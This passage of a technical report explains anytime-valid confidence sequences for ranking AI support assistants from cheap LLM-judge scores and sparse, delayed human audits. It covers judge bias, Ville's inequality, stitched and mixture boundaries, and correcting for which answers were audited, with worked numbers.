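# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for comparing AI systems with selective and delayed audits

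## What is being compared, and why audits are few and late

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals for an unknown average, updated after every observation. The probability that all of them contain the true value is at least a stated level, such as 95%. This guarantee, called anytime validity, lets whoever collects the data check each new interval and stop when it is narrow enough. This report covers the use of confidence sequences to compare several AI systems on the same kind of task, where every output has an automatic score but only a few receive trusted human verdicts, which arrive late.

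### Four support assistants

Suppose a company has to choose among $K = 4$ AI assistants that answer customers' questions. These candidates, which much of the literature calls "arms", may be four different models or one model under four sets of instructions. A language model judge gives every answer a cheap score $F$ between 0 and 1. Human reviewers also check about one answer in ten. Each check is called an audit and gives an audited outcome $Y$, which in this example is 1 if the answer solved the customer's problem and 0 if it did not. More generally, $Y$ can be any score between 0 and 1.

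Audits are few partly because human review is expensive. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a call to an automatic judge at about one cent and a human review at about twenty cents. At those prices, 10,000 answers cost 100 dollars to judge and 2,000 dollars to review in full, or 200 dollars to review at a rate of one in ten. Staff time is probably the tighter limit. In their example, a call-centre supervisor can review a few dozen calls a day out of thousands. Published evaluations also audit a small share of responses. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, automatic judges processed 21,600 responses and human annotators checked 1,000, a little under 5%.

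A judge model answers immediately. Audits take longer because they rely on human experts, who are not continuously on standby, as Ao and colleagues note in the March 2026 version of their paper.

One evaluation is one run of one candidate on one case, and its steps come in a fixed order:

1. The company picks a candidate, using whatever it has learned so far.
2. It draws a fresh case at random from the population of customer questions, and the candidate answers it.
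3. The judge returns the cheap score $F$.
4. The company sets an audit probability $\pi$ for this answer and records it. The choice may depend on the case, the score and all earlier results, but not on the outcome $Y$, which nobody has seen.
5. It tosses the audit coin: a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and requests an audit if the number is at most $\pi$.
6. If the coin called for an audit, the audit is pending until a reviewer returns $Y$. Other evaluations carry on in the meantime.

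*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order of score, probability and coin for a single stream of items. Much of the later mathematics depends on this order. Choosing the candidate before the case prevents anyone from giving the easy questions to a favourite. The probability is also set before the outcome is known, so the coin depends only on information the company could see and record.

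The audit probability also has a minimum, the audit floor $p$, which must be above zero. If some type of answer could never be audited, the judge's error on that type would stay unknown however long the evaluation ran. In the running example, the floor is 0.05. The company audits 5% of the answers that score high for their candidate and 15% of those that score low. The two groups are equally common, so reviewers see 10% of answers overall.

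### The audited mean

What the company wants to know about each assistant is its audited mean, written $\theta_k$ for candidate $k$: the average outcome if reviewers checked every answer it could give to this population of questions. Nobody ever observes this number. It does split into two parts that are easier to get at. The residual of an answer is the audited outcome minus the cheap score, $Y - F$, and since $Y = F + (Y - F)$, taking averages on both sides gives

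$$\theta_k = \mathbb{E}[F \mid k] + \mathbb{E}[Y - F \mid k].$$

A candidate's audited mean is its mean judge score plus the mean residual, which is the judge's average error on that candidate with the sign reversed. Every evaluation helps estimate the mean judge score, but only audits help estimate the mean residual.

The numbers for the four assistants come from a simulation by Ao and colleagues:

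| Assistant | Mean cheap score | Mean residual | Audited mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | +0.12 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.68 | −0.18 | 0.50 |

Each judge score is 0.1 above or below the mean, depending on which of two equally common kinds of case is being scored. The simulation audited more heavily than the company does, at 10% for one kind and 40% for the other. The best assistant has the lowest mean judge score of the four, and the worst assistant comes second. More judging would not help, because after a million judge calls the company would know the first column almost exactly and would choose Assistant 2.

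### Why the cheap score cannot rank the candidates

A judge's bias affects a ranking only if it differs between candidates, because an equal error on every candidate cancels when one mean is subtracted from another. One such bias is self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to score its own outputs above those of other models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) singles it out as especially damaging to evaluation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports sizeable style biases and warns that they could disadvantage models whose training text contained less markdown. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) note that a judge can overstate the gain from an update if it shares the biases of the signal that guided that update.

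The biases can be large. Ahmad and Ahmed J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept a set of video-question answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples in the judge's prompt. When the examples leaned towards "yes", the acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points on one dataset and 20 on another, but leaning towards "no" produced no matching drop. This bias shifts the overall acceptance rate, so it would distort a comparison only if candidates were judged with different prompts, or if one of them produced more borderline answers for a lenient judge to accept.

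*Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judge models and 541,000 judgments, found that the preference for long answers had almost vanished, in sharp contrast to the 2023 literature. But it also found that raw agreement overstated the judges' chance-corrected ability to discriminate by 33 to 41 percentage points, and that some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another. A judge's good record on one task is therefore weak evidence about the next. Even a judge that usually agrees with humans can rank candidates wrongly. The two judges in *SciIntBench* matched the human consensus on about 91% of responses. On a yes-or-no score, 9% disagreement can move a candidate's mean by nine points if all the errors fall on one side, and Assistants 1 and 2 are only five points apart.

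Ao and colleagues prove that no rule can extract the right ranking from cheap scores alone unless something more is known about the bias. Their proof constructs two worlds with two candidates each. In both worlds, each candidate's cheap score is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

In the first world, Candidate 1 has outcome 0.2 when its cheap score is 0 and outcome 1 when its cheap score is 1, so its audited mean is $(0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6$. Candidate 2 has outcomes 0 and 0.8 for the same two scores, so its audited mean is 0.4. The second world swaps the two candidates, so Candidate 2 is better.

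A rule that never audits uses only the cheap scores, which have the same distribution in both worlds. It therefore picks Candidate 1 with the same probability $q$ in both. Its error probability is $1 - q$ in the first world and $q$ in the second. These sum to 1, so at least one of them is at least one half. The argument also holds if the rule chooses adaptively which candidate to run next and when to stop, because at every step the next cheap score has the same distribution in both worlds.

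In this construction, the judge perfectly separates better answers from worse ones within each candidate. It fails only because the same score corresponds to outcomes that differ by 0.2 between the two candidates. Checking that the judge sorts each candidate's answers correctly would therefore not show that its scores are comparable across candidates.

The theorem does not rule out ranking candidates without audits when a limit on the bias is known. If the judge's average error were certain to be at most 0.05 in either direction for every candidate, a gap of more than 0.10 between the judge's mean scores for two candidates would be enough to rank them. The company has no such limit for the four assistants, whose mean residuals range from −0.18 to +0.12, so it has to audit.

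### What an interval promises, and what "at every evaluation" adds

Audits cover only a sample, so the company can only estimate each $\theta_k$ and needs to know how far off the estimate may be. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data. If 1,000 companies each ran the same evaluation on fresh data, at least about 950 of their ranges would contain the true value. The 95% describes the method's reliability over many evaluations, since any single range either contains the true value or does not. This guarantee holds only at one sample size chosen in advance, so we call such a range a fixed-sample confidence interval.

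Let $N$ be the number of evaluations of a candidate so far, $C_N$ the interval at that point, and $\alpha$ the permitted error, 0.05 in this case. Fixed-sample intervals satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta \in C_N) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for each } N \text{ taken separately},$$

while a confidence sequence, in the definition that Gao and colleagues use, satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta \in C_N \text{ for all } N \ge 1) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

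The two conditions differ in where "for all" appears. Under the first, about 50 of the 1,000 companies may have a wrong interval at $N = 100$, a partly different 50 at $N = 200$, and so on, until a great many have been wrong at some point. Under the second, about 50 in total may be wrong at some point during the run. The company may therefore stop whenever it likes, because an interval that contains $\theta$ at every $N$ also contains it at the $N$ where the company stops, whatever the reason for stopping. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) states the guarantee equivalently as coverage at any stopping time, meaning any rule that decides whether to stop from the data seen so far.

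### Three ideas from a coin game

The proofs use three concepts that a simple game can illustrate. A player tosses a fair coin repeatedly, winning one dollar on heads and losing one on tails. Let $S_n$ be the player's total after $n$ tosses.

The filtration is the record of what is known at each time. After $n$ coin tosses, it contains the results of those $n$ tosses and nothing about later ones. Results are added over time and never removed. A decision is legitimate if it depends only on the record so far, so "quit after three heads in a row" is an allowed rule, but "quit just before the next tails" is not, because it depends on a toss that hasn't happened yet.

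A martingale is a running quantity whose expected next value, given the record so far, equals its present value. The player's total $S_n$ is a martingale when the coin is fair. If the player has 7 dollars, the next total is 8 or 6 with equal chance, which averages 7 regardless of how the player reached 7. If the coin favours tails, the expected next total is below the present one, and $S_n$ is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is no larger than its present value. In the evaluation, the running error is the sum of the judge's scores for one assistant after subtracting their true mean from each. It is a martingale because each new difference averages zero given everything before it.

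A martingale may still wander, and a confidence sequence needs a limit on how far. That limit comes from the third notion. A variable $X$ with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2 \sigma^2 / 2} \quad \text{for every number } \lambda.$$

The right-hand side is the exact value for a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$, so the condition requires, roughly, that the tails of $X$ be no heavier than that variable's. A fair coin toss scored as $+1$ or $-1$ satisfies the condition with $\sigma^2 = 1$. Its left-hand side is $(e^{\lambda} + e^{-\lambda})/2$, which expands into terms $\lambda^{2j}/(2j)!$, while $e^{\lambda^2/2}$ has terms $\lambda^{2j}/(2^j j!)$. Since $(2j)!$ is never smaller than $2^j j!$, the inequality holds term by term.

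More generally, Hoeffding's lemma states that any variable confined to an interval of length $L$ is sub-Gaussian with variance $L^2/4$ after subtracting its mean. For the coin, $L = 2$, which again gives 1. For a judge's score between 0 and 1, it gives $1/4$, however the scores are distributed. This is why the method requires bounded scores and assumes very little else about them.

### Three difficulties, and three kinds of evidence

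A textbook interval would be enough if reviewers checked every answer immediately and the company looked at the results only once, on a date fixed in advance. But the company looks repeatedly and stops when the result looks clear, which makes a fixed-sample interval wrong more often than its stated error rate. The company also chooses which answers to audit partly by their scores, so the audited answers are not a representative sample, and a plain average of their outcomes can converge to the wrong value.

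Audit results arrive late, so at any moment some requested outcomes are missing, and these may differ systematically from the ones that have come back. In a review queue that Ao and colleagues simulate, a failed answer takes a reviewer five units of time and a successful one takes one unit, so early results would make every assistant look better than it is. Delay also creates two filtrations. One includes everything requested so far, even outcomes that are still pending. The other includes only what has come back, and the company can act only on that.

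There are three kinds of evidence on how well confidence sequences cope with selective and delayed audits. Proofs apply to every distribution of scores and outcomes that meets their stated conditions, but they guarantee only coverage, and the intervals may be too wide to be useful. In simulations, such as the one used for the four assistants, the experimenter sets the audited means and can therefore count how often an interval misses and how many audits a decision takes, but the simulated conditions may be simpler than real ones.

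In a replay, the experimenter hides the known outcomes of real records and reveals each one only when the procedure selects that record for an audit. Ao and colleagues do this with 385 banking queries from the BANKING77 dataset, each with a published label for the customer's intent, and repeat the label collection 400 times for each method and each tolerance. The answers and the judge's errors are real, but every repetition uses the same 385 queries, and labels arrive immediately unless the experimenter adds a delay.

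## An interval that holds at every evaluation: the proof for one stream of scores

In the simplest case, one assistant receives a score immediately for every answer. The judge's scores for Assistant 1, $F_1, F_2, \dots$, are an example. They have an unknown mean $\mu$, and after $N$ evaluations the company knows their running average $\bar F_N$. The company wants a half-width, the distance from an interval's centre to either end, such that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the interval around $\bar F_N$ contains $\mu$ at every $N$ simultaneously. The same proof would work for audited outcomes if reviewers returned a verdict on every answer immediately.

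The proof turns the running error into a gambler's wealth, bounds how large that wealth can ever become, and converts the bound into an interval.

### The running error and its clock

The running error after $N$ scores is

$$S_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (F_i - \mu) = N(\bar F_N - \mu).$$

The company does not know $\mu$, so it cannot compute $S_N$. But if it knows that $|S_N|$ is below some number $b$, then $\mu$ must lie within $b/N$ of the running average. So the task is to find a boundary, a curve that $|S_N|$ stays under at all times with a stated probability.

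Each increment $F_i - \mu$ averages zero given the record so far, and it lies in an interval of length 1. Recall that, for an increment $X$ with mean zero in an interval of length $M$, Hoeffding's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2 M^2/8} \quad \text{for every } \lambda,$$

which is the sub-Gaussian condition with variance $M^2/4$. The proof is short. Let $g(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$. At $\lambda = 0$ both $g$ and its slope are zero, since the slope there is the mean of $X$. The second derivative of $g$ at $\lambda$ is the variance $X$ would have if every outcome $x$ counted in proportion to $e^{\lambda x}$. This reweighting leaves $X$ in the same interval, and no variable in an interval of length $M$ has a variance above $M^2/4$, because it is never further than $M/2$ from the midpoint. A function that starts at zero with zero slope, and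 whose second derivative never exceeds $M^2/4$, stays at or below $\lambda^2 M^2/8$.

The variance process $V_N$ is the running total of these variance bounds. Each score between 0 and 1 adds $1/4$, so here $V_N = N/4$. The boundaries below limit the running error as a function of $V$ rather than $N$. For a single stream of judge scores this is only a change of units, but it matters when the increments have different ranges, as they do when one audited answer represents ten or twenty unaudited ones. Both $S$ and $V$ stay unchanged while the company runs a different assistant, so the proof holds however the company switches between assistants.

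### The running error as a gambler's wealth

Fix a number $\lambda$ and define

$$L_N(\lambda) = \exp\left(\lambda S_N - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 V_N\right), \qquad L_0(\lambda) = 1.$$

One more score multiplies this quantity by $e^{\lambda(F_N - \mu)}\,e^{-\lambda^2/8}$. By Hoeffding's lemma with $M = 1$, the expected value of the first factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, whatever the record contains. Therefore

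$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_N(\lambda) \mid \text{record up to } N-1\right] \le L_{N-1}(\lambda),$$

and $L_N(\lambda)$ is a supermartingale that is never negative.

For positive $\lambda$, $L_N(\lambda)$ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the scores will run above $\mu$. For negative $\lambda$, the gambler bets that they will run below $\mu$. A larger $|\lambda|$ means more aggressive bets. The term $\lambda^2 V_N/2$ reduces the gambler's wealth just enough that the gambler cannot expect a profit if $\mu$ is the true mean.

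### Ville's inequality

For a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, and any $c > 1$,

$$\mathbb{P}\left(L_N \ge c \text{ for some } N\right) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

A gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a game that is fair or unfavorable has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever holding 40 dollars.

To prove it, let the gambler stop as soon as the wealth reaches $c$, or after $n$ rounds if that comes first. Stopping freezes the wealth, and a frozen amount has an expected change of zero, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. If the wealth reached $c$ within $n$ rounds, the gambler leaves with at least $c$. Otherwise the gambler leaves with at least nothing. Hence

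$$c \cdot \mathbb{P}(\text{wealth reaches } c \text{ within } n \text{ rounds}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{final wealth}] \le 1.$$

Dividing by $c$ and letting $n$ grow without limit gives the result.

Ville's inequality makes continuous checking possible because its $1/c$ bound covers all rounds together. Markov's inequality, a standard bound in probability, gives the same $1/c$ only for the wealth at one round chosen in advance. The bound extends to all rounds because a gambler whose wealth ever reached $c$ could have stopped betting and kept it. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the inequality to page 101 of Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. Later writers often credit Joseph Doob, although Doob acknowledged that Ville proved it first.

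*The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) gives a slightly sharper form of the inequality by replacing the expected starting value with a truncated one. The two forms coincide when wealth starts at exactly one dollar, so the sharper form does not tighten the intervals here.

### A single bet size gives a straight line

Set $c = 2/\alpha$. With probability at least $1 - \alpha/2$, the wealth stays below $2/\alpha$ for ever. Taking logarithms and solving for $S_N$, for a positive $\lambda$, gives

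$$S_N < \frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{2} V_N \quad \text{for all } N.$$

The same argument applied to $-S_N$ bounds the running error from below, again with failure probability at most $\alpha/2$. By the union bound, the probability that either bound ever fails is at most $\alpha$. Together, the two bounds form a confidence sequence that is valid at every evaluation and under any stopping rule.

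Its weakness is its shape. In $V$ the boundary is a straight line, while the typical size of $S_N$ grows only like $\sqrt{V_N}$. The choice

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\alpha)}{v_0}}$$

puts the line as low as possible at one value $v_0$ of the clock, where its height is $\sqrt{2 v_0 \log(2/\alpha)}$. This is exactly the height that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one sample size fixed in advance. Howard and colleagues make the point with a line-crossing bound that David Blackwell published in 1997: at its best point the line matches Hoeffding's bound, while also holding at every other time.

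Away from $v_0$, the line is higher than one designed for that value of $V$, by a factor of $(1+r)/(2\sqrt r)$ at $V = r v_0$. This factor is 1.25 when $V$ is four times $v_0$ or a quarter of it, and about 5 when $V$ is a hundred times $v_0$ or a hundredth of it.

For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $v_0 = 250$, which corresponds to 1,000 scores, $\lambda$ is about 0.17 and the half-width at $N = 1{,}000$ is 0.043. As more scores arrive, the half-width falls towards $\lambda/8$, about 0.021, but never below it, so a company that needs to know a mean to within 0.01 can't get that precision from this interval, however many scores it collects.

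### Averaging over many bet sizes

One remedy is for the gambler to split the dollar among many values of $\lambda$, in proportions given by a probability distribution, and bet each share at its own $\lambda$ throughout. Total wealth is a weighted average of the processes $L_N(\lambda)$. It starts at 1, and its expected next value is no larger than its present one, because this holds for every share. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the total.

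With a normal distribution of mean zero and variance $1/\rho$ for $\lambda$, the average has a closed form:

$$\int L_N(\lambda)\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{2\pi}}\,e^{-\rho\lambda^2/2}\,d\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V_N+\rho}}\;\exp\left(\frac{S_N^2}{2(V_N+\rho)}\right).$$

The total stays below $1/\alpha$ for ever with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Solving for $S_N$ gives the normal mixture boundary,

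$$|S_N| < \sqrt{(V_N+\rho)\,\log\frac{V_N+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}} \quad \text{for all } N.$$

The boundary is two-sided because the normal distribution includes negative as well as positive $\lambda$. Mixing goes back to Ville and to Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests in the 1940s, and Herbert Robbins and his co-workers developed it into boundaries of this kind around 1970.

The boundary grows like $\sqrt{V\log V}$, so the half-width shrinks to zero. The parameter $\rho$ sets the value of $V$ at which the boundary is tightest. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive the best $\rho$ for a target value of $V$, which at $\alpha = 0.05$ is about $V/8.2$. For a target of $V = 250$ this gives $\rho \approx 30$ and a half-width of 0.048 at $N = 1{,}000$, slightly wider than the 0.043 of the best single line. In exchange,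 a poor guess about the target widens the interval only a little. The mixture boundary is about $3.0\sqrt V$ at its target and about $3.6\sqrt V$ at a hundred times that value.

Howard and colleagues also prove that, for the one-sided mixture boundaries, some sub-Gaussian process crosses the boundary with probability arbitrarily close to $\alpha$. An argument that uses only the sub-Gaussian condition therefore cannot lower such a boundary everywhere. It can lower the boundary at some values of $V$ only by raising it at others. Narrowing the interval at every $V$ requires more information about the scores, such as their actual spread.

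### Stitching over doubling blocks

The other remedy uses a separate line for each stretch of the clock. Darling and Robbins introduced this approach in 1967, the same year they published the idea of a confidence sequence. The form below comes from the November 2026 version of the paper by Ao and colleagues. It is the easiest to prove in full and needs no tuning.

Cut the clock into blocks that double in length. Block 0 contains the values $0 < V \le 1$, and block $j \ge 1$ contains $2^{j-1} < V \le 2^j$. The upper end of block $j$ is $U_j = 2^j$. Give each block a share of the permitted error,

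$$w_j = \frac{6}{\pi^2 (j+1)^2}.$$

The shares add up to exactly 1, because $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. For $V$ in block $j$, the boundary is

$$\psi(V;\alpha) = \sqrt{2 U_j \log\frac{2}{\alpha w_j}}.$$

The claim is that $|S_N|$ stays below $\psi(V_N;\alpha)$ at every $N \ge 1$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

*Proof.* Fix a block $j$, write $b_j$ for the height of the boundary there, and choose the bet size $\lambda_j = b_j/U_j$. Suppose that at some evaluation in this block the running error reaches $b_j$. At that moment $S_N \ge b_j$ and $V_N \le U_j$, so

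$$\lambda_j S_N - \tfrac12\lambda_j^2 V_N \;\ge\; \lambda_j b_j - \tfrac12\lambda_j^2 U_j \;=\; \frac{b_j^2}{U_j} - \frac{b_j^2}{2U_j} \;=\; \frac{b_j^2}{2U_j} \;=\; \log\frac{2}{\alpha w_j}.$$

The wealth $L_N(\lambda_j)$ has therefore reached $2/(\alpha w_j)$. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most $\alpha w_j/2$. The same argument applied to $-S_N$ shows that the running error falls to $-b_j$ within the block with probability at most $\alpha w_j/2$. The probability of crossing either boundary in block $j$ is therefore at most $\alpha w_j$. Every positive value of $V$ belongs to exactly one block, so by a union bound over the blocks, the total error probability is at most $\alpha\sum_j w_j = \alpha$.

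Dividing by $N$ turns the boundary into the half-width $\psi(V_N;\alpha)/N$.

Howard and colleagues stitch more carefully. Within each block they use a sloping line that is best near the block's middle, on a logarithmic scale, and then cover all the lines with one smooth curve. The growth factor of the blocks and the rate at which the error shares shrink are both free choices. Longer blocks mean fewer of them to share the error, but a straight line then fits the ideal curve worse at the two ends. With doubling blocks, and shares that shrink like $(j+1)^{-1.4}$, the two-sided result is

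$$|S_N| < 1.7\sqrt{V_N\left(\log\log(2V_N) + 0.72\log\frac{10.4}{\alpha}\right)} \quad \text{for } V_N \ge 1.$$

### Why blocks beat a union bound over evaluations

A cruder proof would skip the blocks, use an ordinary Hoeffding interval with error share $6/(\pi^2N^2)$ at each $N$, and add up the shares. This also gives a valid confidence sequence, but the union bound alone adds a $\log N^2$ term under the square root, so the boundary grows like $\sqrt{V\log V}$.

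Blocks do better because there are few of them. The first million evaluations fall into only 19. Block $j$ starts at about $V = 2^{j-1}$, so $j$ is roughly the logarithm of $V$, and the union bound adds a term of about $2\log j$, or $2\log\log V$. No union bound is needed within a block, because Ville's inequality covers every evaluation there with one bet. Blocks also suit the running error, which changes by at most 1 per score. Its values at $N = 900$ and $N = 901$ are almost the same, so a proof that counts them as two separate risks wastes most of its allowed error probability.

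The law of the iterated logarithm shows that the $\log\log$ cannot go away. Suppose each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that the true variance per score is $1/4$ and $V_N = N/4$ is exact. Then with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{N\to\infty} \frac{S_N}{\sqrt{2V_N\log\log V_N}} = 1.$$

The running error rises infinitely often above every curve $c\sqrt{2V\log\log V}$ with $c < 1$. A boundary that holds at all times, for all scores between 0 and 1, must therefore eventually be at least this high. The boundary of an ordinary 95% interval, about $1.96\sqrt V$, grows too slowly, so a company that watched such an interval forever would be certain to see it exclude the true mean at some point.

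Howard and colleagues show that stitching implies the upper half of the law, which says that the ratio does not settle above 1. At very large $V$, their smooth curve is about 1.2 times the law's limit. Thinner blocks with more slowly shrinking shares bring this factor as close to 1 as one likes, but they give a larger constant for small $V$. The flat-topped doubling-block boundary is between 1.4 and 2 times the limit.

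These long-run factors are not very informative about evaluations of realistic size. As the number of scores grows from a thousand to a million, $\log\log V$ rises only from 1.7 to 2.5, and the constants beside it matter more.

### The interval for scores between 0 and 1

Take $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N = 1{,}000$ scores. The clock stands at $V = 250$, which lies in block 8, between 128 and 256. The block's upper end is $U_8 = 256$ and its error share is $w_8 = 6/(81\pi^2) \approx 0.0075$. The boundary is

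$$\psi(250;\,0.05) = \sqrt{2\cdot 256\cdot\log\frac{2}{0.05\cdot 0.0075}} \approx 66.3,$$

and the half-width is $66.3/1{,}000$, or about 0.066. If the judge's average for Assistant 1 is 0.580 at this point, the interval runs from 0.514 to 0.646.

With only a few scores, the interval provides little or no information. At $N = 4$ the half-width is 0.72, so an interval around an average of 0.580 covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The half-width first falls below 0.5 at $N = 15$.

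The boundary is flat within a block, so the half-width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ until the block ends and then jumps. At $N = 1{,}024$ the clock reaches 256, the last value in block 8, and the half-width is 0.065. At $N = 1{,}025$ block 9 begins, with an upper end of 512, and the half-width rises to 0.093, so the company would appear to know less after one more score. The half-width does not return to 0.065 until $N = 1{,}466$.

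The company can keep the running intersection of its intervals, which extends from the highest lower end so far to the lowest upper end so far and never widens. With probability at least 95% all the intervals contain $\mu$, and then their intersection does too, so this does not increase the probability of error. If the average stays at 0.580 from $N = 1{,}024$ to $N = 1{,}025$, the new interval alone runs from 0.487 to 0.673, while the intersection is no wider than the earlier 0.515 to 0.645.

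The intersection assumes that $\mu$ stays constant. If a vendor updates the model behind an assistant halfway through the run, the early and late intervals surround different means, and their intersection can become empty. Howard and colleagues think drift is the likely cause when this happens. They consider the plain intervals more sensible for a changing mean, and they warn against discarding the old data and starting again, because the analyst would suddenly go from a very precise estimate to knowing almost nothing. When the mean is constant, the intersection is empty with probability at most $\alpha$, so an empty intersection can also be used to detect a change in the mean.

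The jump comes from the flat top of each block, which the proof does not need. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the running error ever crosses the sloping line for $\lambda_j$, inside block $j$ or outside it. All the lines hold together with the same total error probability $\alpha$, so one may use whichever is lowest at the current $V$. This bound is an intermediate step in the proof by Howard and colleagues. With the bet sizes from the doubling-block proof, it gives a half-width of 0.065 at both $N = 1{,}024$ and $N = 1{,}025$.

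The half-widths of the different constructions at $\alpha = 0.05$ are as follows, with the single line and the mixture both set for $V = 250$:

| Scores $N$ | Single line | Normal mixture | Doubling blocks | Smooth stitching | Union bound over evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.236 | 0.191 | 0.223 | 0.194 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.095 |
| 1,025 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.094 |
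| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.0217 | 0.0056 | 0.0080 | 0.0067 | 0.0117 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0215 | 0.0019 | 0.0023 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |

Just after a new block starts, the doubling-block interval is hardly narrower than the one from the crude union bound. The normal mixture has a worse growth rate than either stitched boundary, but it is the narrowest from 10,000 scores until about 80 million, when smooth stitching becomes narrower. For this reason Howard and colleagues recommend mixtures for practical work and would use their stitched formula only where a simple closed form is essential. The advantages of the doubling-block boundary are that a reader can check its whole proof in a few lines and that it holds from the first score.

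None of these intervals depends on a large-sample approximation. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) also reviews asymptotic confidence sequences, the counterparts of intervals based on the central limit theorem. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, so it is weaker for a company that might stop after 200 scores.

Howard and colleagues prove that the guarantee is equivalent to coverage at any random time, including one chosen with hindsight rather than by a stopping rule. If the company looks back over a finished run and reports the interval from the evaluation at which Assistant 1 looked best, that interval still contains $\mu$ with probability at least 95%.

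### A boundary that had to be replaced

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues used the smooth stitched curve, with the constant 5.2 where the two-sided formula above has 10.4. They set $V = N/4$ for the judge's scores and stated the resulting intervals for every evaluation, starting with the first. But the formula contains the term $\log\log(2V)$, which is undefined for the first two scores. The inner logarithm is $\log 0.5$, which is negative, at $N = 1$ and $\log 1 = 0$ at $N = 2$, and neither value has a real logarithm. A program that followed the formula literally would fail there.

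The theorem does not cover the formula's value at $N = 3$. Howard and colleagues prove the curved boundary for $V \ge 1$, which here means $N \ge 4$, and hold the boundary at its $V = 1$ value for smaller $V$. For a two-sided error of 0.05, this flat value is 3.17, whereas the formula gives 2.52 at $N = 3$.

The practical harm is small. Three scores between 0 and 1 cannot produce a running error above 3, so the correct interval for the first three evaluations is the whole range from 0 to 1. Using that interval until $N = 4$ would have repaired the statement.

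The constant 5.2 comes from the one-sided version, which limits only the chance that $S_N$ ever rises too high. A two-sided interval needs $\alpha/2$ on each side, which turns $5.2/\alpha$ into $10.4/\alpha$. The March appendix halves the error in this way, and its proof requires an error of $\delta/(2K)$ for each candidate, where $\delta$ is the total permitted error. The main text instead uses $\delta/K$.

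Read literally, the main-text formulas guarantee only that the total error is at most $2\delta$, so intervals labelled 95% have a proven coverage of 90%. With four candidates and $V = 250$, correcting this increases the half-width for the judge's scores by only about 4%.

In the November 2026 version, Ao and colleagues replaced the curve with the doubling-block boundary. Its error shares already include both sides, and block 0 begins just above $V = 0$, so the formula has a value for every score. They acknowledge that its flat pieces make it more conservative than a smooth curve. At $N = 1{,}000$ the new half-width is slightly larger than the old one, 0.066 against 0.064, but at $N = 1{,}025$ it is nearly one and a half times as large.

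## Correcting for which outputs were audited

The proof for a single stream works for any bounded score that the company has for every evaluation. But the company has audited outcomes for only about one answer in ten, which it selects by its own rule. To put an interval around an audited mean, it first needs a number for every evaluation, audited or not, whose long-run average is that mean.

### Why averaging the audited outcomes fails

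The plain average of the outcomes that reviewers return can be biased when some outputs are more likely to be audited than others. Suppose an assistant solves the customer's problem in 80% of its high-scoring answers and 40% of its low-scoring ones, and the two groups are equally common. Its mean over all answers is 0.60. If the company audits 5% of the high-scoring group and 15% of the low-scoring group, three quarters of the audits come from the low-scoring group. As audits accumulate, the plain average converges to $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4 = 0.50$ instead of 0.60.

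In general, if the audit probability $\pi$ depends on the case and the score, the plain average tends to $\mathbb{E}[\pi Y]/\mathbb{E}[\pi]$. Its error is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi Y]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi]} - \theta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, Y)}{\mathbb{E}[\pi]}.$$

The plain average is therefore safe when the audit probability is uncorrelated with the outcome, such as when every answer has the same chance of an audit. Ignoring the judge's score does not guarantee this. Ao and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of case. One kind always succeeds and is always audited, while the other always fails and is audited with probability $p$. The plain average tends to $1/(1+p)$, which is 0.91 for $p = 0.1$, although the true mean is 0.5.

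The error can also reverse a ranking. In a second example from the same paper, two candidates have cheap scores $F$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The company audits every output that scores above 0.5 and audits each of the others with probability $p = 0.1$. Candidate 1's outcome always equals its score. Candidate 2's outcome is 1 when its score is at most 0.5, and $1 - F$ otherwise.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
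|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome, scores above 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mean outcome, scores up to 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Audited mean | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Limit of the plain average | 0.70 | 0.32 |
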